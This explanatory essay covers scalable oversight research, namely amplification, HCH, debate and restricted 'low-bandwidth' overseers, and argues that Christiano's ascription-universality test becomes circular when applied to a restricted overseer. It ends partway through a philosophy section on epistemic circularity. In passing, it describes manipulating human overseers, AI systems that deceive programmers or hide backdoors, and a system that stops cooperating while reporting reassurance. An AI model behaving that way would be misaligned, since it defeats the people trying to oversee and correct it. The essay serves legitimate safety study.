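# Circularity in judging whether a restricted human perspective is good enough to establish safety

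## What is a restricted human overseer, and why build one?

People train AI systems partly by judging what the systems do, and scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that deals with work too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Most proposals in the field give the judge more help, usually from other AI systems. A smaller group also limits what the judge sees. A restricted human overseer is a person who supervises an AI system but only ever sees inputs from a small, fixed set, such as a few words at a time. Paul Christiano, who worked on these methods at OpenAI, proposed the restriction as a defence against manipulation, because it is harder to manipulate someone who reads very little. That person also knows less than other people, so it is hard to say from whose standpoint the arrangement counts as safe.

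### Judging what nobody can judge alone

A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but tasks such as setting economic policy are harder to evaluate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes such tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge someone else's performance. Waiting for results can be slow, since it may take ten years to learn whether a transit system was well designed. A proxy such as user-reported satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a system that optimises hard for it may learn to keep up appearances or manipulate the users.

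Amplification combines many copies of a human or a model, each answering small questions, into a more capable system. Suppose a person has to decide which of two transit designs is better. They ask several copies of a model which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. The person combines the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. The model then trains on the combined answer and improves a little, so the person has better assistants in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates a vast team of copies of that person. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and the model learned them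 nearly as fast as when it was trained on correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer a question if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This tree of Hughs can make progress if each one answers what he can and splits up the rest, but not if each just passes his question along. For example, a Hugh who cannot prove a conjecture can ask for three lemmas that would settle it, and the copy who receives one of them can ask for smaller lemmas. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano thought it was the best available way to specify "a human's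 enlightened judgment". Nobody knows how much such a tree could do. Christiano guessed that ten levels, with ten subquestions and one day per person, could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and he added that most people are less optimistic.

Debate replaces the cooperative tree with a contest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only one of the many possible lines of argument. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting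 a lie. If so, the line the debaters choose to argue over is evidence about the lines they don't pursue.

### Why more copies do not stop an attack

All of these schemes need their human participants to cooperate. Sometimes participants fail to do so purely by chance. Suppose each copy of a person turns destructive at random on one day in a million. Extra copies are a good remedy for this. If three copies vote and their lapses are independent, two will lapse together on only about three days in a trillion.

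An attack is an input that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively. It might be a clever argument for sabotaging the project, a blackmail threat, or an odd string that exploits a quirk of human psychology. Copies of one person share that person's weaknesses, so an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt the others that read it. A corrupted copy can also spread the attack to other copies by including it in its answers. A model that learns by imitating the person picks up the same weaknesses, and a process that searches hard for whatever wins human approval is likely to find those weaknesses.

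Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He hoped to solve it by breaking inputs into simpler pieces. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and $k_0$ the complexity of questions so basic that nobody can split them further. If $k_0 < k_A$, the group can break any input of complexity $k_A$ or more into pieces that are all below $k_A$. No member sees anything complex enough to be an attack, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on an individual. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again, and with enough rounds no feasible attack should remain.

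Complexity here means, roughly, how hard an input is to stumble on. Christiano imagined a person picking questions at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. Half the time the person picks a random question and then takes a random subquestion from the work of answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that this process yields question $Q$, the complexity of $Q$ is $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$. A given subquestion $Q'$ can turn up under many larger questions: asking when an event happened helps to decide whether it caused the Great Depression, and also whether it followed from the Spanish flu. If each of the larger questions $Q_i$ has $N$ subquestions, then

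$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

So $Q'$ is simpler than the original question $Q$ whenever $Q$ holds less than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of the $Q_i$. Informally, nobody should be able to guess the original question from a subquestion. With 16 subquestions, each must discard about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano was confident that this was not the right definition and expected a better one, so the argument is a sketch of what a proof would need.

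### Meta-execution

He proposed doing the splitting by meta-execution. Its basic object is a message, which contains text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the person. Someone who opens a message can read the text and see the pointers, but not what they point to. She can then open a pointer, create another copy of herself, send a message to a copy, or reply and finish.

Suppose the question is which number on a list is smallest. The first copy sees only a pointer to the first element, *green*, and a pointer to the remaining elements, *purple*. She asks a second copy for the smallest element of *purple* and receives a pointer to it, *red*. She then asks a third copy whether *green* or *red* is smaller, and returns the pointer to the smaller one as her answer. She has found the smallest number without reading any of them. The third copy doesn't have to read a whole number either,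 because she can compare the two a digit at a time.

One of Christiano's examples of an attack uses a person who fails badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". Meta-execution would stop this attack by giving the words to separate copies of the person, so that no copy reads the whole phrase. The attacker would then have to get the copies to compose the phrase themselves, and the copies can make that unlikely by varying their wording at random.

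Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because at some point the overseer has to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. She can judge the steps separately and then review an outline of her own reasoning. Christiano noticed that a bad argument might survive this review, because the outline of how it convinced her might also convince her, and so on for each further outline. He struggled to construct a plausible example, and was unsure whether such an argument would really be a flaw.

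A group can also be uncooperative even when each of its members is cooperative. For example, one copy works out what the user values and another works out which behaviour is best according to those values. Each step looks innocent, but together they start an optimisation that may resist the user's corrections. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

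### How little the overseer sees

If the splitting goes far enough, the result is what Christiano called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. William Saunders thought that many readers had missed this part of the plan, and in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) he distinguished two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day with an input, reads as much of it as time allows, and handles requests in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer, another name for the restricted overseer, processes only inputs from a finite set, and everything else is passed from copy to copy without being read.

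Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders converted those sizes into things a person might look at:

| What the overseer looks at | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of an arbitrary 4-bit greyscale image | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words of an arbitrary phrase, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
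| Letters of an arbitrary lowercase string | 5 | 20 |

At the cautious end, then, the overseer can read one short and unsurprising sentence, or any two words at all.

Because the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the person's response to every input and from then on use that list in place of the person. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. One practical reason to keep a human in the role is that the table would take so long to write. At thirty seconds per entry, a billion entries would take one person over four thousand working years.

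The table also changes what the AI learns. Amplification was appealing partly because the AI would pick up human ways of reasoning, including common sense. Saunders argued that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people must first work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, and the AI then learns from that explicit reasoning. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's plan, asked whether this would again require researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system.

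### What the restriction throws away

Christiano credited Wei Dai with the clearest example of the drawback. A person who has seen many French phrases beside their English equivalents learns to translate, but may be able to access that knowledge only by translating a sentence. If the task of translating a French sentence is split up so that no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system retains no knowledge of French and can only recommend consulting a dictionary.

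Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to go on breaking tasks down anyway. His reply was that the group does not need to contain a skill if it can learn a good policy for using skills that exist outside it. It could consult human translators, weigh the benefit of their help against the risk that it misleads, and store what it learns for later use. Outside information stays dangerous on this plan, but the danger is at least separate from the problem of training the agent. The plan does require that a large enough group of restricted overseers can still become arbitrarily capable, apart from the particular knowledge it lacks, and Christiano left that open. (His later work on ascription universality, a property of systems whose beliefs dominate any that one can reasonably ascribe to a computation of limited complexity, belongs to the same line of thought.)

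There may also be another way to break down some skills that look indivisible. Saunders quotes Christiano's report of three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge cannot see. One debater says it is a cat because the ears are pointed. When challenged, he says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and inferred that amplification could classify images. Three informal rounds are weak evidence for that, and as Saunders pointed out, the process is nothing like how a person recognizes an image by sight.

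Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, suspected that the overseer would lose more than skills like French. He uses corrigibility to mean roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control, and much of what people know about that is also tacit. They use context to guess what an ambiguous request means, and they build up a picture of the person asking. An overseer who works in small chunks would read requests too literally and fail to notice a second meaning. Dai also doubted that learning from outside humans would solve the problem. The system would risk corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted humans if it learned in large chunks, and it would miss the same tacit knowledge if it learned in small ones.

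In the discussion that followed, Christiano answered that misreading a request is a failure of competence. He wanted to guarantee that the system would not act to escape correction, and he expected it to be competent enough for correction to fix the remaining errors. His answer defends the claim about the system's intentions but leaves open how competent the system would be after the splitting. One commenter pointed out that overseers who see more might be competent but corruptible, while those who see very little might be safe but inept, and that it is uncertain whether any point in between is both safe and competent enough.

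### Where the idea stands

Little discussion of the restricted overseer has appeared since 2019. In 2018, Saunders understood Christiano to think that low-bandwidth oversight was the version most likely to work. In an online exchange the following year, one participant recalled that Christiano was evenly split between high and low bandwidth. The other participant, Evan Hubinger, who had recently published *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), thought a low-bandwidth overseer "unlikely to be competitive". He meant that it would fall behind systems that developers train without such limits. He gave no argument for this there, and said he would rather handle strange inputs with some kind of filter. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model, and puts no limit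 on what the human reads.

Milder restrictions remain common. A judge may work from a summary that others have prepared, or see only the transcript of a debate. Christiano and colleagues already let the human look at small parts of a hundred-page document, though their reason was the document's length. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements in a debate partly for security, because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to hack anyone's mind. Their one experiment used a severely restricted judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the correct answer won 88.9% of the time.

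Later experiments give the judge much more to read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters quote evidence in free-text debates, and the judge can interact with them between turns. Such a judge keeps the common sense that a restricted overseer gives up, but can still be swayed by persuasive arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time based on their prior beliefs and 57.6% of the time after a debate. Listening to a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement.

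## How does checking the overseer become circular?

Suppose an AI system has to write an original short story but copies one from an obscure book. The overseer can't search every book, so it rewards the story. An overseer that knew everything the AI knew would have caught the copying. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) tries to define an overseer of this kind. Roughly, a question-answering system $A$ is universal if it is better informed than any computation $C$ simple enough for it to oversee. Christiano called this preliminary version "ascription universality". The circularity appears when someone applies this definition to a restricted overseer.

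### What a computation believes

Christiano finds out what $A$ believes by asking it. If $A$ answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, that counts as its belief. This method would misjudge a Spanish speaker who has to answer in English, or anyone who lies, but it suits a system whose purpose is to answer users' questions.

Ascribing beliefs to $C$ is harder, since it may be a neural network that doesn't answer questions. If $C$ plays chess, one can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, for example that black wins a certain line of play. If $C$ outputs 1 for some number but would have output 0 if the number were composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime. One can also ascribe beliefs to a single part of $C$, or treat a bilingual system's Spanish and English answers as two sets of beliefs.

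Christiano required $A$ to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to $C$, rather than choosing one of these methods. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that prints "yes" to everything doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem just because "yes" happens to be correct. One commenter objected that outputs can't settle what an imperfect reasoner believes, so the interpreter ends up deciding. This doesn't undermine the definition, which doesn't assume that there is one right answer. Silly ascriptions are also harmless. Someone may say that an adding program has opinions about what pleases God, but nothing in the program works to make those opinions accurate, so $A$ can easily do as well.

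In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Hubinger describes a more worrying gap. If someone records the output of a system that deceives its programmers for every input, and runs the resulting table in its place, the table takes the same deceptive actions but contains no reasoning to which anyone could ascribe a deceptive belief. Hubinger thought something like this could happen in practice, because training can leave the results of unsafe reasoning in a model that does none of the reasoning itself. Christiano replied that the table is easy to compete with and that the concern should be the process that produced it. So $C$ will often be a whole training process.

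### When one set of beliefs dominates another

We can't define a better-informed reasoner as one that is more accurate about every quantity, because no reasoner can achieve this. Suppose a hidden die shows a two. Ann knows only that the number is even, and Ben knows nothing about it. Ann gives "it's a six" a probability of 1/3, while Ben gives it 1/6. The right value is zero, so Ben is closer, although Ann knows everything he knows and more.

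Christiano therefore made the comparison from somebody's perspective, meaning a set of expectations about every quantity of interest. Here the perspective will usually belong to the developers, the people who have to decide whether the system is safe. From a perspective $\mathbb{E}$, the beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominate the beliefs $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$,

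$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the judging perspective, so $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is what the developers expect $X$ to be.
- $\mathbb{E}^1$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ are the beliefs under comparison, for instance the overseer's and the AI's. The superscripts are labels and not powers.
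- $X$ is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as the number of hours a power station will run next week. A yes-or-no fact counts as 1 or 0.
- $\Phi$ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer expects about 30 hours and the AI expects about 70".
- The vertical bar means "given that".
- "Nice" means, roughly, that $\Phi$ is simple to define and that anyone can confirm it, when it is true, by looking up finitely many expectations to limited precision.

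The left side is what the developers expect $X$ to be once they have learned $\Phi$. The right side is what they then expect the overseer's estimate of $X$ to be. Dominance means that the two are always equal. In the power station example, the developers learn that the overseer estimates 30 and the AI estimates 70, and they go with 30. If they thought the AI's estimate might contain something useful that the overseer had missed, they should go higher than 30. Under dominance they never do, so they must think that the overseer has already taken in everything useful in the AI's beliefs.

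Christiano wasn't sure that this was exactly the right condition. When $X$ depends on what $\mathbb{E}^1$ or $\mathbb{E}^2$ predicts, the self-reference can produce a paradox. He also pointed out that dominance depends on how someone describes the beliefs. Two programs might output the same number, one because it did a long calculation and the other because a programmer typed in a guess. The developers could reasonably trust the first program but not the second.

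For any fixed $A$, some computations have more sophisticated beliefs than $A$ does, so Christiano used a family of systems $A[C]$ whose resources grow with the complexity of $C$. The family is ascription universal, from the perspective $\mathbb{E}$, if for every computation $C$ the stated beliefs of $A[C]$ dominate whatever beliefs any reasonable method ascribes to $C$. He wanted $A[C]$ to need only slightly more power than $C$. In an idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is. In a practical version, it can also examine $C$. For example, debaters could share a neural network's weights and activations throughout its training.

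### Why a subjective standard might be enough

Under this definition, the developers believe that $A[C]$ is better informed than $C$, but they could be wrong. Christiano thought the belief was enough for his purpose. Suppose $C$ proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the developers expect $A[C]$ to know about any backdoor that would work, they don't expect the trick to succeed. People work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad, and a method that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that motivated them. Something bad may still happen, and Christiano wanted people to keep looking for new reasons to expect it. He also saw that anyone who searches through enough computations may find one that tricks $A$ by luck, so he proposed treating the whole search as $C$.

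The standard requires the developers to keep trusting the overseer after learning any nice fact about its beliefs and the AI's, so it doesn't let them ignore every danger that people fail to notice. But $\Phi$ contains information only about those two sets of beliefs. If the developers learned what some third party believed, they might well stop trusting the overseer, and dominance doesn't rule this out. The standard therefore depends heavily on what the developers knew to begin with.

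The overseer also can't ignore reasoning that nobody understands. Suppose $C$ finds a simple program that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs it on a new image. The developers expect the new label to be right because the program worked on the training images, even if they don't know how it works. So $A$ has to match everything the program computes about the new image.

Christiano sketched how HCH, the idealised tree of humans, might do this when the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the program's deductions and find that the rules fit the past data well. By Bayes' theorem the rules are then probably true, and HCH can apply them to the new case. A physical simulation is harder. If $C$ simulates a room atom by atom and Alice is in the room, one might ascribe all sorts of beliefs about Alice to $C$, and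 HCH would have to find the connection between atoms and people before it could compete. Christiano hoped that finding the connection would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He was most worried about computations that work but are opaque.

In these sketches, HCH can see the data on which $C$ trained. This access matters for a restricted overseer because a large enough group can sometimes reconstruct reasoning by doing more work, but it can't recover a fact that has left no trace in what it can see.

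### The overseer has to know what the developers know

Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no fact, and suppose the developers are certain that $Y = 1$. The formula then implies that the overseer must know $Y$ too, and that the developers must be sure that it does. When $X$ is $Y$, the left side is 1, because nothing the developers learn about the overseer's beliefs will change their minds. The right side must then also be 1, so the developers must expect the overseer's estimate of $Y$ to be 1 on average. Since the estimate can't be more than 1, they must be certain that it is 1.

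The same goes for every other fact the developers know. According to Christiano, a debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's perspective, but a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Paul's perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano didn't think this was a serious problem for ordinary products. Engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree, as with anything engineers build. The engineers can reduce the gap by having the product defer to the user's beliefs, although Christiano added that such evaluations have to stop somewhere.

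One commenter thought the requirement was too strong. If a developer thinks of a random number and tells nobody, the overseer can't know it, and the formula fails for a trivial reason. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X]\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X],\, \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big].$$

This means that once the developers know the overseer's estimate of $X$, learning more about the two sets of beliefs won't change their own estimate. The private number causes no problem here because the developers already know it, so both sides equal it.

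Christiano replied with a counterexample. Let $Y$ be a bit that the developers know and the overseer doesn't. Let $Z[0]$ and $Z[1]$ be two hard-to-estimate quantities that the overseer and the AI know and the developers don't. Let $X$ be $Z[Y]$, the quantity that $Y$ picks out.

For instance, suppose a lorry can take the coast road (0) or the mountain road (1), and $X$ is how many minutes of delay it will meet. The developers know the driver and know that he always takes the mountain road, so $Y = 1$. They know nothing about the traffic. The overseer has studied the traffic and knows that the delay is 10 minutes on the coast road and 90 on the mountain road, but it knows nothing about the driver. It gives each road an even chance and expects a delay of

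$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 90 = 50.$$

If the developers hear only that the overseer expects 50 minutes, they expect 50 too, because they know which road the lorry will take but not whether it is the slow one. If they then hear the overseer's estimate for each road, they expect 90.

| Quantity | Overseer's estimate | Developers, told only the overseer's 50 | Developers, told its estimate for each road |
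|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$, the road taken | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $Z[0]$, coast road delay | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| $Z[1]$, mountain road delay | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| $X$, the lorry's delay | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Learning more about the overseer's beliefs has raised the developers' expectation from 50 to 90, so the weaker condition fails. The original condition also fails, because the developers expect 90 and know that the overseer expects 50.

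The overseer is missing one bit of information, but it gets a question about traffic wrong, even though it knows far more about traffic than the developers do. So the developers can't just list the facts the overseer lacks and trust it about everything else, because every question whose answer depends on one of those facts is affected.

The lorry case is easy to fix by telling the overseer which road the driver takes, because that fact fits into a short message. But a restricted overseer loses the kind of knowledge that doesn't fit into one, such as someone's ability to translate French by reading a whole sentence.

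### The circle

Christiano did not think that his idealised versions of HCH and debate would be universal without restricted overseers. He wanted a set of inputs small enough that each person behaves reasonably on all of it, yet rich enough for the whole system to be universal. So the restriction is there to make universality possible. But it also takes knowledge away, and universality requires the overseer to have all of the developers' knowledge. The argument goes like this:

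1. Some inputs would make a human overseer stop behaving cooperatively, so the developers restrict what each overseer sees.
2. The restriction removes knowledge and skills that people can only use on large inputs.
3. A system is universal from a perspective only if it knows everything that someone with that perspective knows.
4. The developers have some of the knowledge that the restriction removed. From their perspective, then, the system is not universal.
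5. If anyone is to show that the system is universal, they have to do it from an impoverished perspective, one that lacks the removed knowledge.
6. A result from that perspective gives the developers a reason to feel safe only if the perspective is good enough, even though it leaves out things they know.
7. Somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and they have to judge it from some perspective.

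The first five steps follow from the definition and the claim that some of the removed knowledge can't be put back. One could escape the argument at step 2 by finding a way to break every relevant skill into small pieces, as Christiano hoped to do for recognising images. At step 7 he saw a risk of begging the question, or assuming what one set out to prove. One could make the judgement from three obvious perspectives: the developers', the impoverished one, and the amplified system's.

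Suppose the developers use their own perspective. By step 4, the system fails the strict test, but so does every other restricted system whose overseers have lost something the developers know. The test therefore can't distinguish a good restricted overseer from a bad one. The developers need a looser standard under which some gaps don't matter, but it is hard to know which gaps those are. In the lorry example, if the delays were 50 and 52 minutes, the overseer would say 51 and be wrong by one minute. If they were 10 and 90, it would be wrong by 40. The size of the error depends on the traffic, and the developers wanted an overseer because they don't know about the traffic.

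The overseer could help them by reporting that the choice of road makes a big difference. It can do that because it knows there are two roads. But an overseer that can no longer notice a second meaning in a request may not know there is anything to report.

Someone judging from the impoverished perspective doesn't know which road the driver takes either. After learning all of the overseer's beliefs about the traffic, they expect a delay of 50 minutes, just as the overseer does, and the formula holds. It would also hold if the lorry were carrying medicine that spoils after an hour. The system passes whether the missing fact is trivial or disastrous, so the developers can't tell from the pass which it is. Christiano acknowledged something close to this in the discussion below his post. He wrote that if an impoverished perspective gives no reason to expect that $C$ will trick $A$, then either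 $C$ won't, or it will and the perspective is too weak to tell. He was replying to Wei Dai, who thought it sensible by default not to trust a perspective poorer than one's own.

The person with the restricted perspective may suspect that they are missing something, but anyone can suspect that. To judge this particular overseer, they would need to know what sort of thing is missing and how often it matters, and the restriction took away that knowledge too.

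That leaves the amplified system, which may by now know more than the developers and more than any of the people inside it. The developers could ask it whether its overseers know enough. Its answer is good evidence if the system is trustworthy, but whether it is trustworthy depends on whether its overseers know enough. A system that had picked up a systematic error from them could give the same reassuring answer, and so could one that had stopped cooperating. (Christiano's method of finding out what $A$ believes by asking it already assumes that $A$ answers honestly.)

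The formula gives the same result when the amplified system's own beliefs serve as the judging perspective, so that $\mathbb{E}$ is $\mathbb{E}^1$. If the system already knows all of its own expectations and all of the AI's, then learning $\Phi$ changes nothing, and both sides of the formula equal $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$. Such a system passes by its own standard, however wrong it is about the world.

If the developers bring in somebody else, such as a panel of outside experts, they then have to judge whether the experts' perspective is good enough. This is a regress, and it becomes circular if the experts base their verdict on information the system provides.

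A restricted overseer's perspective may still be adequate, and the developers may have good grounds for thinking so. But the definition can't supply those grounds, because it only covers what follows once they have chosen a perspective.

### Is the definition to blame?

Christiano concluded that judging from an impoverished perspective is "probably OK, but it's definitely subtle". He gave no argument in the post for the "probably OK" part. In the discussion he said he wasn't really worried, because he expected the definition to change before anyone built a system that was universal only from an impoverished perspective. Until then, he thought it was good enough to guide the next steps of research. This is a reason to continue the research, but it would be a weak reason to deploy a system.

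He did see some appeal in impoverished perspectives. Any proof of a statement like "running this AI will turn out well" would probably have to start from less than its author knows, since nobody can write down everything they know as premises. So the problem could also come up for an unrestricted overseer if somebody tried to prove it safe.

Christiano regarded the dependence on $\mathbb{E}$ as an artefact of his definition. He was optimistic that a better definition would avoid it, probably by working directly on what makes a belief justified. One could then define $A$ as universal if it captures every belief that $C$ is justified in holding, without mentioning a judge. But he called this a hard problem. Philosophers have long worked on very similar questions without making the kind of progress he needed, and he saw no immediate way to approach it.

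Such a definition would remove step 3. The overseer would no longer fail merely because a developer spoke French or had thought of a random number. But it would still have to match what $C$ knows. A network trained on a lot of French text may well have justified beliefs about what a French sentence means, and the restricted overseers would have to recover those beliefs from the training data in small steps. The developers would also still need a way to establish that a given system met the new definition. Christiano thought an account of justified belief might help with this too, and might even be necessary.

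Hubinger's post defines a system as ascription universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it, "relative to our current epistemic state". This compares what a system says with what it knows, whereas Christiano compared one system with every simpler computation. Christiano thought Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run, and mentioned that Geoffrey Irving was using the name "belief closure" for a similar property at OpenAI. But Hubinger's definition still depends on what "we" currently know. If the judges' perspective is impoverished, they may fail to see that a system's hidden beliefs contain anything new, so the question of whether their perspective is good enough comes up again.

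Some later work looks for rules of good estimation that don't depend on everything a particular person believes. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studies heuristic estimators. Its *Research update* explains that a heuristic estimator takes a formally specified quantity $Y$ and a set of formal arguments $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$, and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m)$ that takes the arguments into account. The researchers ask whether an efficient algorithm can do this in a way that matches intuitively valid reasoning. Such an estimate depends on arguments that anyone can inspect, which is some of what an account of justified belief would have to provide. However, nobody has a formal specification of "this overseer knows enough", so the method doesn't yet apply to the question at step 7.

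Adam Shimi, who wrote an explanation of universality in 2020, thought readers should pay less attention to the formula. He called universality an open theory problem, meaning that researchers have intuitions and are looking for a definition that captures them, and he compared it to the search for a good definition of goal-directedness. He thought Christiano's main contribution was to ask what it takes for one system to understand everything another knows, and that ascription universality was a partial answer.

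If Shimi is right, the circularity may be a defect of one early attempt rather than a limit on restricted oversight in general. But the intuition behind that attempt also has a problem, because developers want an overseer that understands everything the AI understands, and they have deliberately made this one ignorant. Whatever the final definition is, they will need a reason other than the overseer's own assurance to think that the ignorance is harmless.

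## When does a self-supporting check prove nothing?

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he will say yes either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses Reid's example to explain what is wrong with testing a source of belief by relying on that same source. Developers who ask an amplified system whether its overseers know enough are in much the same position. But people also check what they saw by looking again, and few of us think that is ridiculous. Philosophers disagree about whether the two cases differ and, if so, how.

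### The problem of the criterion

The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics were struck by how much people disagree. To settle a disagreement, one needs a criterion that separates true beliefs from false ones. But people disagree about criteria too, and the natural way to test a criterion is to see whether it picks out beliefs one already knows to be true. This test is circular, because one needs the criterion to know which beliefs are true.

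Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem of the criterion in the twentieth century, said that one can start from particular things one knows and work out a criterion from them, or start from a criterion and work out what one knows. He preferred the first approach, but admitted that one can't deal with the problem without begging the question. Christiano saw the same risk of begging the question in asking whether an impoverished perspective is good enough.

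The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the problem for sources of belief, such as eyesight, memory or a guru. It comes from two assumptions:

1. You can know that a belief from a source is true only if you first know that the source is reliable.
2. You can know that a source is reliable only if you first know that some beliefs from it are true.

You could use a second source to check the first, but then the second needs checking, and people have a limited number of sources. If both assumptions are right, nobody knows anything. Many philosophers therefore reject the first assumption and say you can know by sight that there is a tree outside before you know anything about how reliable eyesight is. This avoids scepticism, but it also seems to let people use a source to support itself.

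### Conclusions as premises, and methods that support themselves

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) distinguishes epistemic circularity from logical circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, as in "the overseer knows enough, therefore the overseer knows enough". The argument is valid, but anyone entitled to the premise doesn't need it. An argument is epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with beliefs that come from that source. The problem is how someone came to believe the premises, which don't include the conclusion.

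Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston looks to see whether you are right. He checks many more of your beliefs the same way, finds that 97% of them are true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable. None of his premises is about reliability, but he used his own senses to establish every one of them. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Even if ecology could predict where goldfinches will be, its predictions would rest on earlier observations. Alston called a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

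Alston also thought that his argument about the goldfinch could justify its conclusion. Suppose that when something looks like a tree, and you have no reason to think otherwise, you are justified in believing that it is a tree. Alston rejected the further requirement that you have a justified belief that things usually are as they look. Anyone who requires that belief, he argued, must explain why the look of the tree plus the belief is enough, without another belief about how reliable the combination is. The demand has no natural stopping point, so he thought it arbitrary to make it even once. If he was right, you can trust perception in practice and have justified beliefs about goldfinches and trees without first having justified that trust. You can then use those beliefs in an ordinary inductive argument that perception is reliable.

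Alston saw two limits to this argument for the reliability of perception. It can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person has no reason to accept its premises. It also can't provide what he called full reflective justification, which requires defending every premise you use, then every premise of those defences, and so on. Anyone who tries this will soon have to use the claim that perception is reliable to defend that same claim, and the epistemic circle then becomes a logical one.

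He later pointed out a further difficulty in a 1993 book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal-ball gazer can use its track record to show that it is reliable. The same holds for any source, so this kind of support doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues in its summary that he was right to be uneasy and that his view has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

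This is a serious difficulty for developers, who are trying to tell adequate perspectives from inadequate ones. Even if Alston was right about justification, they would learn only that a favourable judgement of the restricted perspective, made from within it, is a good one if the perspective is adequate.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of the problem in 2000. He was attacking reliabilism, the theory that you are justified in believing something if you came to believe it by a reliable process. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells the case. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. One morning she looks at the gauge and reasons like this:

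1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

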